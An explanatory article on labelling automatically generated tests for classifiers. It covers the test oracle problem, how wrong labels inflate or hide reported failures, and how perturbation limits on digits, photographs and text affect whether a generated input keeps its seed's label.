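# Labelling automatically generated tests when the classifier under test is the only classifier available

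## What a test of a classifier consists of

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort messages into spam and not spam, or images of handwritten digits into the digits 0 to 9. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them on examples with known answers until the outputs mostly match, rather than writing rules for telling a 5 from a 6. To test a classifier, testers give it inputs and compare its outputs with the correct answers. Software can generate any number of new inputs, but they come without correct answers. In the hardest case, the only tool available to supply those answers is the classifier being tested.

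Suppose a tester gives a classifier an image of a 5 from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier receives the image as a grid of 28 × 28 brightness values and returns ten numbers, one for each digit. The digit with the largest number is its output, say 6. To test the classifier, the tester must compare this output with the correct answer, 5, which comes with the image in the collection. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, find the same four parts in every software test: an input, the program, its output, and whatever decides if the output is correct. Testers call this last part the *oracle*. It can be a person, a rule, a known label or another program.

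*You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that learn one user's habits, such as how that user files email. The user is the only oracle for these programs, because nobody else can say which folder was right. The paper defines a "test case" as an input together with the classifier's output. A test case becomes a test when the user decides whether the output is right.

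### True labels and assigned labels

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, put the set-up into symbols. Let X be the set of possible inputs, here all grids of pixel values, and Y the set of labels, here the ten digits. The function O gives each input x its correct label O(x), the *true label*, which is the answer competent people would give. The *classifier under test*, f, is an approximation of O that developers have trained on a finite number of labelled examples. A test with input x fails if

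f(x) ≠ O(x),

where f(x) stands for the single label in which the classifier has the highest confidence. Dunn and colleagues add that testers have no direct access to O, and that if they had, there would be no need to train f. A program that computed O would already be the perfect digit reader, and people would simply use it.

So for a new input, the definition depends on a value that no program can supply. A test suite instead contains an *assigned label* y, which is treated as the correct answer but may be wrong. A *reported failure* occurs when f(x) ≠ y, and a *true failure*, a real mistake by the classifier, occurs when f(x) ≠ O(x). The two agree when y = O(x), but a wrong y can make a correct classifier look faulty or hide a faulty one.

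Labels can be wrong, or at least debatable, even in the datasets the whole field relies on. In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) point out that when a classifier is trained from labelled examples, the dataset acts as the oracle, and nothing guarantees that it is right. They ran four well-known classifiers on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. For 2,269 of the images, or 4.5%, none of the four had the dataset's label among its five best guesses. Many of these may be errors by the classifiers, but ImageNet also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and it is hard to see why one would be the true label for a photograph of a portable computer and the other a mistake.

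### Why testers generate inputs

Developers usually test a classifier by holding out part of the labelled dataset from training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. This avoids the problem of missing answers because every held-out image already has a label.

Testing on held-out images can miss faults because the images come from the same source as the training images and share their peculiarities. Dunn and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on pictures of castles and palaces labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, so that it learned to go by the weather. Such a classifier scores well on held-out pictures with the same pattern. Only pictures with the pattern reversed reveal the fault, and a tester who does not already suspect that the classifier relies on the sky has no reason to collect them. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) conclude more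 generally in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that high accuracy on standard datasets does not guarantee reliable performance in the real world. A larger and more varied test set would help, but collecting and labelling one is often too laborious.

Recent language models show a related gap between a good average and dependable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups easy questions in families of four, one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer each question four times and get all sixteen answers in a family right, the average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is expected, since sixteen tries offer more chances for error than one. But if errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the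 time. The errors evidently cluster in particular families, and a single average does not show which ones.

The same project also illustrates how much work the answers take. The researchers dropped questions that people found hard, which left 251 families. They then audited these for ambiguous wording, variants that had drifted from the original task, wrong official answers and problems with the automatic grading, and threw out 115. They had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong at least once, and this filter also favours questions whose official answer is wrong.

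*Test input generators* are programs that produce new inputs for a classifier, usually by searching for ones it gets wrong. Most start from a *seed*, an existing input with a known label, and alter it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical search. The program makes a batch of altered images. For each one, it takes the classifier's confidence in the expected class and subtracts its highest confidence in any other class. It keeps the images with the lowest results, combines and alters them again, and stops once a result drops below zero, which means the classifier prefers another class. The search never checks whether the altered image still shows what the seed showed.

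### Three images made from a 5

That omission matters because the classifier's output for an altered image can differ from the assigned label for more than one reason. Maryam and colleagues print three generated digits that a classifier got "wrong", and only one of them is a fair test. The table gives a similar, made-up example with three images generated from a 5. All three are labelled 5, and the classifier outputs 6 for each.

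| Altered image | What people see | Valid? | Label preserved? | Is the output 6 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 leans a little to one side | a 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| The lower curve has closed into a loop | a 6 | yes | no | no, 6 is correct |
| The strokes have broken up into specks | no digit | no | no | there is no correct answer |

All three count as reported failures, and the classifier is at fault in one.

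*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as *valid* if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. The paper separates validity from realism, since a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look very odd and still be recognisable as an animal. *Label preservation* means that the generated input still has the true label of its seed, or of the class that the tester asked a generator to produce. The looped image is valid, so a check of validity alone would accept it with the wrong label. In Riccio and Tonella's digit tests, which all started from 5s, one generated image was a convincing picture of a house number that people read as a 1.

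Dunn and colleagues' formal definition simplifies by treating O as if every possible grid of pixels had a correct label. Most grids look like noise and, like the image of specks, have no correct label. It is more accurate to define O only on valid inputs. For other inputs, f still returns a digit, but f(x) ≠ O(x) has no meaning.

### The test oracle problem

In software engineering, the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input is called the *test oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. The remark that nobody would train f if O were available resembles an older one by Weyuker, quoted in the survey, that "non-testable" programs were written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that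 Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists.

Ordinary programs, by contrast, often have *partial oracles*, which can expose some wrong outputs even when nobody knows the right one. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Any year it reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4, so if it returns "true" for 2023, it has a bug. This rule is only a partial oracle because it would miss a wrong "true" for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. Where a written specification exists, testers can derive many such rules from it.

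Crashes take even less work to detect. A program that stops with a memory error has almost certainly done something wrong, whatever its purpose. In *fuzzing*, testers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to crash, so they need no expected outputs. Many programs also reject invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function for real numbers should raise an error when given a negative number.

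A trained classifier gives testers few ways to tell that an output is wrong. Riccio and Tonella note that a classifier of animal pictures raises no error when it receives a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal. Similarly, a digit classifier assigns a digit to any grid of the right size, and each of the ten digits is a valid output, so no single output looks wrong in itself. There is also no specification to check against, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a 5, which is the reason for training a network in the first place. Testers can still use relations between outputs, for example that making an image slightly brighter should not change the digit. Checking such a relation shows whether the classifier is consistent, but not which digit is correct.

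### Expected outputs copied from the code

When no specification is available, some tools for testing ordinary software, such as EvoSuite, Randoop and Microsoft's IntelliTest, choose inputs for a piece of code, run it, and record its output as the expected output. This is useful in regression testing, which checks whether a later change breaks something that worked. But an oracle of this kind treats the code's current behaviour as correct, so it misses any bug that is already there, as Mughal and Bilal point out.

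*Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), the first report of a study with Zoltan Micskei, describes faults that the researchers planted in open-source code. One fault, in a Bitcoin library, made a method that should compare two amounts of money always return "true". If a tool runs this method on two different amounts, it writes a test in which "equal" is the expected answer. The test passes while the bug remains and fails once somebody fixes it.

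People who review generated tests can miss a good share of the wrong expectations that defenders of such tools assume a developer will notice. Honfi and Micskei gave 54 master's students 15 tests each, with comments in the code that described the correct behaviour, and asked which tests encoded a fault. Only two students got all 15 right. The median student misjudged 33% of the fault-encoding tests and 25% of the correct ones. In *Classifying generated white-box tests* (2019), Honfi and Micskei later reported on 106 students and four projects in all, with a median error rate of 20% and an average of about two minutes per test. The students were new to the code, and the people who wrote it might do better.

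Language models can also base a test's expectations on what the code does, though they could in principle infer what it was meant to do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model became worse at recognising correct expectations when the code shown with them was buggy. In one case it rejected an expected value because it had concluded from the code that the method should return −2.

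Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests generated from faulty code enforce the fault. They planted faults in 145 past code changes from three Python projects, had a language model write tests from the faulty code, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Existing tools would do worse than these figures suggest, because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and so discard the tests that reveal a bug in it. The study kept those tests. It used only planted faults that the projects' own tests had missed, so the faults were not a random sample.

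The simplest form of *self-labelling* is to run the classifier f on a new image and store its output as the assigned label. This takes one line of code, and the resulting test passes however bad the classifier is.

### Where a label can come from

Mughal and Bilal suggest judging an oracle by the evidence a tester would give if somebody challenged its verdict. For a generated image of a 5, the tester might point to the seed, which was labelled 5, and argue that the alteration was too small to change the label. If the image was not made from a seed, the label may come from the generator. Some generative models take a class as part of their input, and the tester relies on the model having drawn the requested digit. The label may also come from the classifier under test, either directly or through another tool that depends on it.

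Another model can also supply the label, but the label's usefulness depends largely on how independent the two models are. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed program above several programs written by one language model, because programs with a common origin may well share mistakes. The remaining source of labels is a person who looks at the image. Dunn and colleagues consider this too costly to do for every generated test. Groce and colleagues expect people to have little patience for the task, because earlier work with spreadsheet users suggests that they will judge perhaps fewer than ten cases.

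## What a wrong label does to a test result

A generated test can fail because the classifier is wrong or because the assigned label is wrong. How often the label is at fault depends on two rates. The first, λ, is the share of generated inputs whose assigned label is wrong. The second, e, is the classifier's true error rate, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the true label. We assume for now that every input has a true label and that the classifier errs as often on wrongly labelled inputs as on the others.

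### Four outcomes

The table shows what happens to 10,000 generated inputs when 2% of the labels are wrong. One classifier has a true error rate of 1%, the other of 10%.

| Assigned label | Classifier's output | Outcome | Share of inputs | e = 1% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | correct pass | (1 − λ)(1 − e) | 9,702 | 8,820 |
| right | wrong | true failure, reported | (1 − λ)e | 98 | 980 |
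| wrong | right | false alarm | λ(1 − e) | 198 | 180 |
| wrong | wrong | hidden failure, if the output repeats the wrong label | λe | 2 | 20 |

With more than two classes, a classifier in the last row can output a third label that is neither the true label nor the assigned one. The test then reports a real failure by chance. The next formula omits these inputs because they are so few.

The share of reported failures that are sound is

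(1 − λ)e / [(1 − λ)e + λ(1 − e)].

For the classifier with 1% errors, this gives 98 out of 296, or a third. For the one with 10% errors, it gives 980 out of 1,160, or about 85%. The number of false alarms is nearly the same for both, since it depends mostly on the labels, while the number of true failures differs tenfold. So the better the classifier, the less likely a reported failure is to be real, and a flawless classifier would still produce 200 reports, all false. The ratio of true failures to false alarms is roughly e/λ, and when the two rates are equal, half the reports are correct.

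Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, note that labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when those filters were trained on labels from the same source. If the users' errors are unrelated to the filter's, most of the cases where such a filter disagrees with the labels are mistakes by the users.

### Wrong labels in standard datasets

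A λ of 2% is not pessimistic, even for labels that people assigned. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels fitted badly with a trained classifier's predictions, and crowd workers then checked the flagged examples, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The rate for ImageNet was 5.8%. It rose to nearly 20% when experts also checked some unflagged images, though more than half of the problems they found there were images that also showed a second class.

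Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, using trained annotators who could consult suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

The figure is similar for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven volunteers inspect every page over about two years. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 1.5% where a second category fitted equally well.

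### Why reports contain more wrong labels than the suite

In the first example, 2% of all inputs have a wrong label, but 67% of the reported failures do (198 of 296). This is because a good classifier disagrees with nearly every wrong label and with few right ones, so the wrong labels are concentrated among the reported failures. A tester who checks a random sample of the whole suite will find about 98% of the labels right and may wrongly conclude that 98% of the reported failures are real.

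*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives a formula for this. If a share λ of all inputs is wrongly labelled, and a filter keeps a share k of all inputs and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones, then the share of wrong labels among the kept inputs is λc/k. In the example, c is 99% and k is 2.96%, which again gives 67%.

Guo measured the effect on the relabelled ImageNet images by keeping only those that classifiers got wrong, as makers of difficult benchmarks often do. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the whole set and 28% of the images that a single network got wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong, the share was 61%. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the hard cases that benchmark makers want.

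The effect can be even stronger when classifiers are very accurate. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the answer most people give. But about half of the 13 to 36 images that Guo's strictest filter kept had wrong labels.

Tests for language models show a similar pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study got wrong. In the three questions it prints, the models agree with one another against the official answer. One refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. No clinician checked the 107 questions, so they are only suspected errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flags suspicious items using a statistical model of test-takers' ability. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with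 3% of the rest.

Wrong answers by a single model can be much better evidence of model error. In *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of language models in Korean, defective questions accounted for only 342 of 5,808 incorrect responses.

A test generator creates wrong labels as well as selecting them, while a benchmark filter can only select those that already exist. In a series of images where a 5 slowly closes into a 6, a perfect classifier switches its output exactly where people stop seeing a 5. A search for an output other than 5 can therefore succeed only by reaching an image that no longer shows a 5. Maryam and colleagues' search program doubles the size of its alterations whenever a round brings no improvement, so a classifier that withstands small changes is tested with larger ones, which are more likely to alter what people see.

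The search stops as soon as the classifier's output changes, so every test image it produces is reported as a failure. In Riccio and Tonella's house-number tests, people still saw the seed's digit in an average of only 38% of the valid images.

### Errors that the classifier shares with the labels

All the sums so far treat the classifier's errors as independent of the label errors. If, in addition, every wrong label is equally likely, the reported failure rate r follows a formula given by Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. For n classes,

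r = λ + e(1 − nλ/(n − 1)).

With ten digits and the rates from the first example, the formula, which includes the third answers, gives an r of 2.98%, about three times the true error rate. Almost all the mistakes caused by wrong labels are false alarms, because the classifier would repeat, on average, fewer than one of the 200 wrong labels by chance.

A tester who knows λ can solve the formula for e. For a good classifier, though, a small error in λ causes a large relative error in the estimate of e. If λ is 2% and the tester believes it is 2.5%, the estimate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

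Real label errors are seldom random. Of the pages labelled "letter" that Larson and Leach moved to another category, 84% were memos. The same confusion occurs in both the training and test pages of RVL-CDIP, so a classifier can learn it in training and repeat it on the test. LayoutLMv3, a network that uses a page's text, layout and image, gave the old label for 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages with a corrected category, and the corrected one for 15.7%. The original test counts each repeated error as a success. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warned that high accuracy on a test set with systematic errors may only show how well a classifier has learned them.

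No classifier could reach the best published score on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, by giving only correct answers. Of the 40,000 test pages, 3,677 are labelled with the wrong category or fit none of the 16 categories. A classifier that scores 98.8% disagrees with the assigned labels on only 480 pages, so it must have given the assigned label on at least 3,197 of those 3,677.

Suppose a generated suite again has 10,000 inputs, 200 of them with wrong labels. The classifier errs on 98 correctly labelled inputs, repeats 150 of the wrong labels and gives the true answer for the other 50 mislabelled inputs. The suite reports 148 failures although the classifier made 248 mistakes, so the score is 98.5% instead of 97.5%. The wrong labels raise the score here because the classifier repeats most of them, but they would lower it if the classifier mostly contradicted them. A language model that answers its own test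 questions may likewise repeat errors it made in the answer key.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived bounds on the true error rate for cases where the labeller and the classifier are not independent. Simple counting shows that the true error rate e is at least |r − λ| and at most r + λ, where r is the reported failure rate and λ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If a suite reports 2.96% failures and 2% of its labels are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 5%.

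How much wrong labels affect a classifier's test result depends heavily on where it learned its task. When Volkov and colleagues applied their new labels, the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, the strongest network they tested among those trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of any gain comes from the new labels, which accept several answers for some images. But on images with a single class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was correct 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was far ahead on images whose original labels were correct.

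*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports an extreme case of false alarms in a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. After experts changed 211 labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. However, models had helped to choose which labels the experts reviewed, so the selection probably favoured labels that differed from models' answers.

### Comparing classifiers

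If label errors are random in the way the formula assumes, the classifier with fewer true errors still has fewer reported failures on average. With ten classes, this holds as long as λ is below 90%. But improvements look smaller than they are. Halving the true error rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the reported rate only from 2.98% to 2.49%. More tests can help distinguish the two versions. Lam and Stork calculated that, at realistic error rates, surprisingly few noisily labelled samples are as useful as one perfectly labelled sample.

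Toner and Storkey proved that no other kind of label error guarantees the right choice for every set of classifiers. In one experiment, they changed 42% of the labels unevenly and picked the decision tree that scored best on the noisy labels. Its true accuracy was 18% below the best tree's. When they trained a neural network on the same data, the version that scored best on the noisy labels was nearly the best one, so choosing by noisy labels can work in practice even without the guarantee.

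On RVL-CDIP, shared errors reversed a comparison between two classifiers. LayoutLMv3 beat a simple linear classifier by 94.8% to 93.1% on the original labels. After Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and removed pages they could not correct, the linear classifier led by 94.8% to 94.6%, without any retraining.

Northcutt and colleagues found a larger reversal on the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected. Under the corrected labels, NASNet fell from first of 34 networks to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The way they found these images probably exaggerates the effect, because ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18, had suggested the corrections that crowd workers then confirmed. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. On ImageNet as a whole, the ranking hardly changed.

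A test score can be nearly right even when many verdicts on individual images are wrong. Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier classifier had failed. In the rescoring, 26% of the best classifier's reported failures were correct answers, and 13% of its passes were errors. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy moved only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

If testers generate tests by running a new search against each classifier, the search may have to move further from the seed to find failures in the more robust one. More of the failures reported for that classifier may then be false, because the input's correct label is no longer the seed's. Two classifiers with the same number of reported failures can therefore differ widely in true failures.

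### Retraining on the reported failures

Developers may also add the reported failures, with their assigned labels, to the training data to improve the classifier. In the first example they would add 296 images, 198 of them with wrong labels. A looped 5 that the classifier correctly classified as a 6 would be added as a 5. A few hundred such images among tens of thousands may change little overall, but they are likely to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a wrong label can do the most harm.

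Stopping training early can limit the damage from wrong labels. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST digits after randomly replacing some of the labels. After full training, it was 34% accurate on correct labels. It was 88% accurate when they stopped training once its accuracy no longer improved on separate images with equally noisy labels. This method relies on the true label being the most common one for every kind of input. That condition can easily fail among reported failures, where two in three labels may be wrong.

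Retraining on wrong labels can also inflate the next test score, because the classifier has learned to repeat the generator's errors. Data from another source can expose the problem. When LayoutLMv3 was trained on corrected labels and scored on corrected test pages, its accuracy was only 2.7 points above the original result. On 1,002 pages that Larson and Leach collected elsewhere, training on the corrected labels raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it recognized handwritten pages better.

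## Keeping a known label by limiting the change

Testers usually label a generated input by reusing the label of its seed, assuming that a slight change does not alter the true label. This takes no extra labelling work, but the number of wrong labels depends on how the tester limits the change.

### The perturbation function and the similarity constraint

Dunn and colleagues describe the method with two functions. The *perturbation function* t(x, p) takes a seed x and a parameter p and returns a new input. If t rotates images, p is an angle. If t adds noise, p is a whole grid of numbers, one for each pixel. The *similarity constraint* d(p) accepts or rejects each value of p, and it has to meet one condition:

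if d(p) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x) for every input x.

With such a pair of functions, a tester can turn one labelled image into any number of labelled tests. If d(p) is true and f(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x), then f has misclassified the new image, because O(x) is also the new image's true label. The tester then only has to search for values of p that meet both conditions. This search is fast for a neural network because the tester can calculate which small adjustment of p makes a wrong output more likely.

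If a constraint allows any change that moves no pixel by more than a set amount, it cannot preserve the label of every image, however small that amount is. A picture of a 5 can be turned into a picture of a 6 through a long series of steps, each within the limit. If every step kept the label, the 6 at the end would still be labelled a 5. The constraint can work only for seeds that lie far enough from images of any other digit, and the tester has no formula for identifying those seeds.

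### Distances between images

The simplest perturbation adds a number to each pixel, so that t(x, p) = x + p. Testers usually limit the size of p with one of two measures. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the *L∞ norm* is the largest change to any single pixel. The *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The chosen norm must not exceed a limit ε, which the tester sets so low that people can hardly see the change.

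Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, turn this constraint into an explicit oracle. An altered image passes if it lies within a distance b of some correctly labelled image and the classifier gives both the same output. Ideally, people would judge whether the two images are close enough, but asking them is expensive, so the oracle uses a norm to measure the distance. They add that the right value of b depends on the problem. Because the oracle only compares the classifier's outputs with each other, the test also passes if the classifier misclassifies the original image and repeats the mistake on the altered one.

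Labels do seem to survive when the bound on the change is very tight. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that uses the classifier itself to choose what noise to add to an image. At each step, the tool calculates which pixel changes would lower the classifier's confidence in its original answer and raise its confidence in the four runners-up. It also favours changes that activate chosen neurons, to try to exercise more of the network. It continues from an altered image only if the L2 distance to the original is below 0.02 on the paper's scale. The researchers looked at all 366 images that had changed a classifier's output and found none that now showed something else. This is good evidence that tiny changes preserve labels, although the researchers did the checking themselves and the images came from at most 120 seeds.

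Larger bounds are riskier because a norm measures the size of a change but not its effect on the digit. If an MNIST image is faded so that black pixels rise to 0.3 and white ones fall to 0.7, the digit is still readable, but the L2 norm of the change is about 8.4 (0.3 × 28). Redrawing one stroke can turn a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, which gives an L2 norm of at most 4.5 (√20). A bound of 5 would therefore exclude the harmless change and allow the one that makes the label wrong.

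### Small changes that alter what people see

The example of a 3 that becomes a 5 comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). An *adversarial example* is usually an image with a small change that alters the classifier's output but not what people see. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, which they call *invariance-based* adversarial examples, where a small change alters what people see but not the classifier's output.

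For each of 100 test digits, the researchers' program found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then altered the test digit toward that image, within a set bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

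| Limit on the change | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| few pixels changed, about 26 on average | program | 55% |
| each pixel by at most 0.3 | program | 21% |
| each pixel by at most 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| each pixel by at most 0.4 | program | 37% |
| each pixel by at most 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The people were not simply careless, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 untouched digits.

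The researchers also tried the altered images on a network with a guarantee that other researchers had proved. For 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its output from the correct label. On the 100 images that the program made within this bound, the network gave the seed's label 96% of the time, so a test suite with inherited labels would have reported almost no failures. But the network agreed with the people on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the seed's label stays correct throughout the permitted range.

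Wrong labels of this kind also favour classifiers that agree less often with people. On the images within the 0.4 bound that people had relabelled, an ordinary network gave the people's answer 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist pixel changes, did so 8% of the time. A test suite that kept the seeds' labels would count each of these correct answers as a failure.

With a measure like the L2 norm, no choice of ε admits every image that keeps the seed's label and excludes every image that doesn't. For a given seed, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that produces a different digit. If ε is larger than ε*, the permitted images include some with wrong labels. If ε is smaller, the tests leave out larger changes that would have kept the label, and the classifier may fail on those.

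A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own true label than to any image with a different one. Given such a distance, a tester could pick one labelled example of each digit and always label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance would therefore also provide the function O.

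The researchers set out to change the label, so these experiments do not show how often an ordinary test generator changes one. Random noise of the same size would rarely turn one digit into another. A generator searches for changes in the classifier's output, and for a fragile classifier it finds them long before the digit changes. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image task with classifiers that could withstand changes of this size. They expect the same problem in photographs, where an object can be small. In one of their examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is invisible.

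### Rotation, fog and redrawn strokes

Testers can also restrict the kind of change rather than the number of altered pixels. They may rotate or shift an image, change its brightness or contrast, add artificial fog, or cover part of it with a black square. Shifting a digit by two pixels changes many pixel values drastically, but people still recognize the same digit. People can also judge a rotation of ten degrees more easily than a change with an L2 norm of 4.5.

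The tester still has to set a limit, and the right limit depends on the image. A 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label when rotated by 180 degrees, while a 4 no longer looks like a digit. Thick enough fog makes any image unrecognizable. MNIST digits are white on black, so a black square over the left edge of an 8 can make it look like a 3.

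In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) change the shape of the strokes instead. Their tool, DeepJanus, first converts the grid of pixels into a line drawing made of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that determine how it bends. DeepJanus moves these points slightly and converts the drawing back into pixels. The result has smooth strokes and looks like handwriting, whereas an image with pixel noise looks as if it came from a faulty camera.

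Smooth strokes can still form the wrong digit, and DeepJanus makes use of this. It searches for pairs of similar drawings, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and tries to make the pairs as varied as possible. The pairs mark what the paper calls the *frontier of behaviours*, showing how far a digit can change before the classifier's output does. People can then judge whether the drawings on the frontier still show the seed's digit. In the paper's example, a poorly trained classifier failed on clear 5s, while a well-trained one failed only on drawings that people would also struggle with, including one near a 5 that could pass for a 9.

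A frontier of unreadable drawings is therefore a good result, but only a person can recognise it as one, because there are no written guidelines for the shape of a 5. DeepJanus also generates roads for a simulated self-driving car, and there a written standard could replace part of the human judgement. The researchers compared the roads on the frontier with American highway design guidelines and found that the better driving system failed almost only on roads that broke those guidelines.

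### Limits measured on people

Testers can avoid guessing the limit by measuring what people can still recognise. Hu, Salay and colleagues (*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, 2022) did this for eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and contrast. About 2,000 people viewed photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Five people judged each image.

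To compare different kinds of change, the researchers put them on one scale of visual change. Zero means no visible loss of quality, and higher values mean that less of the original's visual information remains. People's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on unaltered photographs at 0.84 for frost and at 0.48 for random changes of colour. Up to these points, a classifier's accuracy should not fall either. None of the 13 networks tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, though on ImageNet photographs most fell short by less than half a percentage point.

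Guessed limits can be far from the measured ones. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of artificially damaged photographs, exceeds the human limit for brightness but stays well below it for noise, blur and frost. The limits also differ between collections, so testers have to measure them again for each new source of images. On the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

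Even a measured limit does not guarantee that each image keeps its label, because it is based on average accuracy. When contrast was altered, accuracy held for changes up to 0.77, but people's answers for individual images began to change at 0.28. Presumably some answers went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. The task was also very coarse. People may still recognise a car in an image too damaged for them to tell a sports car from a convertible, which is the kind of distinction an ImageNet classifier has to make. The short viewing time, however, makes the limits stricter, since people would recognise more if they could look for longer. The scale suits changes such as noise, blur and brightness but not rotation, so it could not have detected the 6 that becomes a 9.

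### Replacing words

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, because readers can see every altered word. Generators for text replace words with similar ones or paraphrase whole sentences, and assume that the meaning stays the same. A change to a single word can break this assumption. For example, if a generator deletes "not" from "I do not like the movie", the review becomes positive but keeps the label "negative".

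Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often such labels are wrong. They ran four generators on five collections of text for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions mean the same. Of 8,000 generated tests, 3,262 were reported failures. The researchers took a random 100 from each collection, and three people labelled each one. In 44% of the 500 tests, the majority label differed from the assigned label.

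One generator changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" and wrongly kept the negative label. Another replaced "charged" with its legal synonym "indicted", producing a question about whether it is OK to leave a phone plugged in "after 100% indicted". Automatic measures of similarity often miss such changes in meaning. Many represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it occurs, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. In BERT, a widely used language model, the similarity of "accept" and "reject" is 0.846, where 1 is the maximum.

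A change of meaning does not always change the label. People judged that 71% of the sampled tests had lost the original meaning, while 44% had a wrong label. For example, replacing "at home" with "at the cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the review positive, although the two sentences would not count as equivalent in another task. A similarity constraint for text therefore has to fit the task as well as the sentence.

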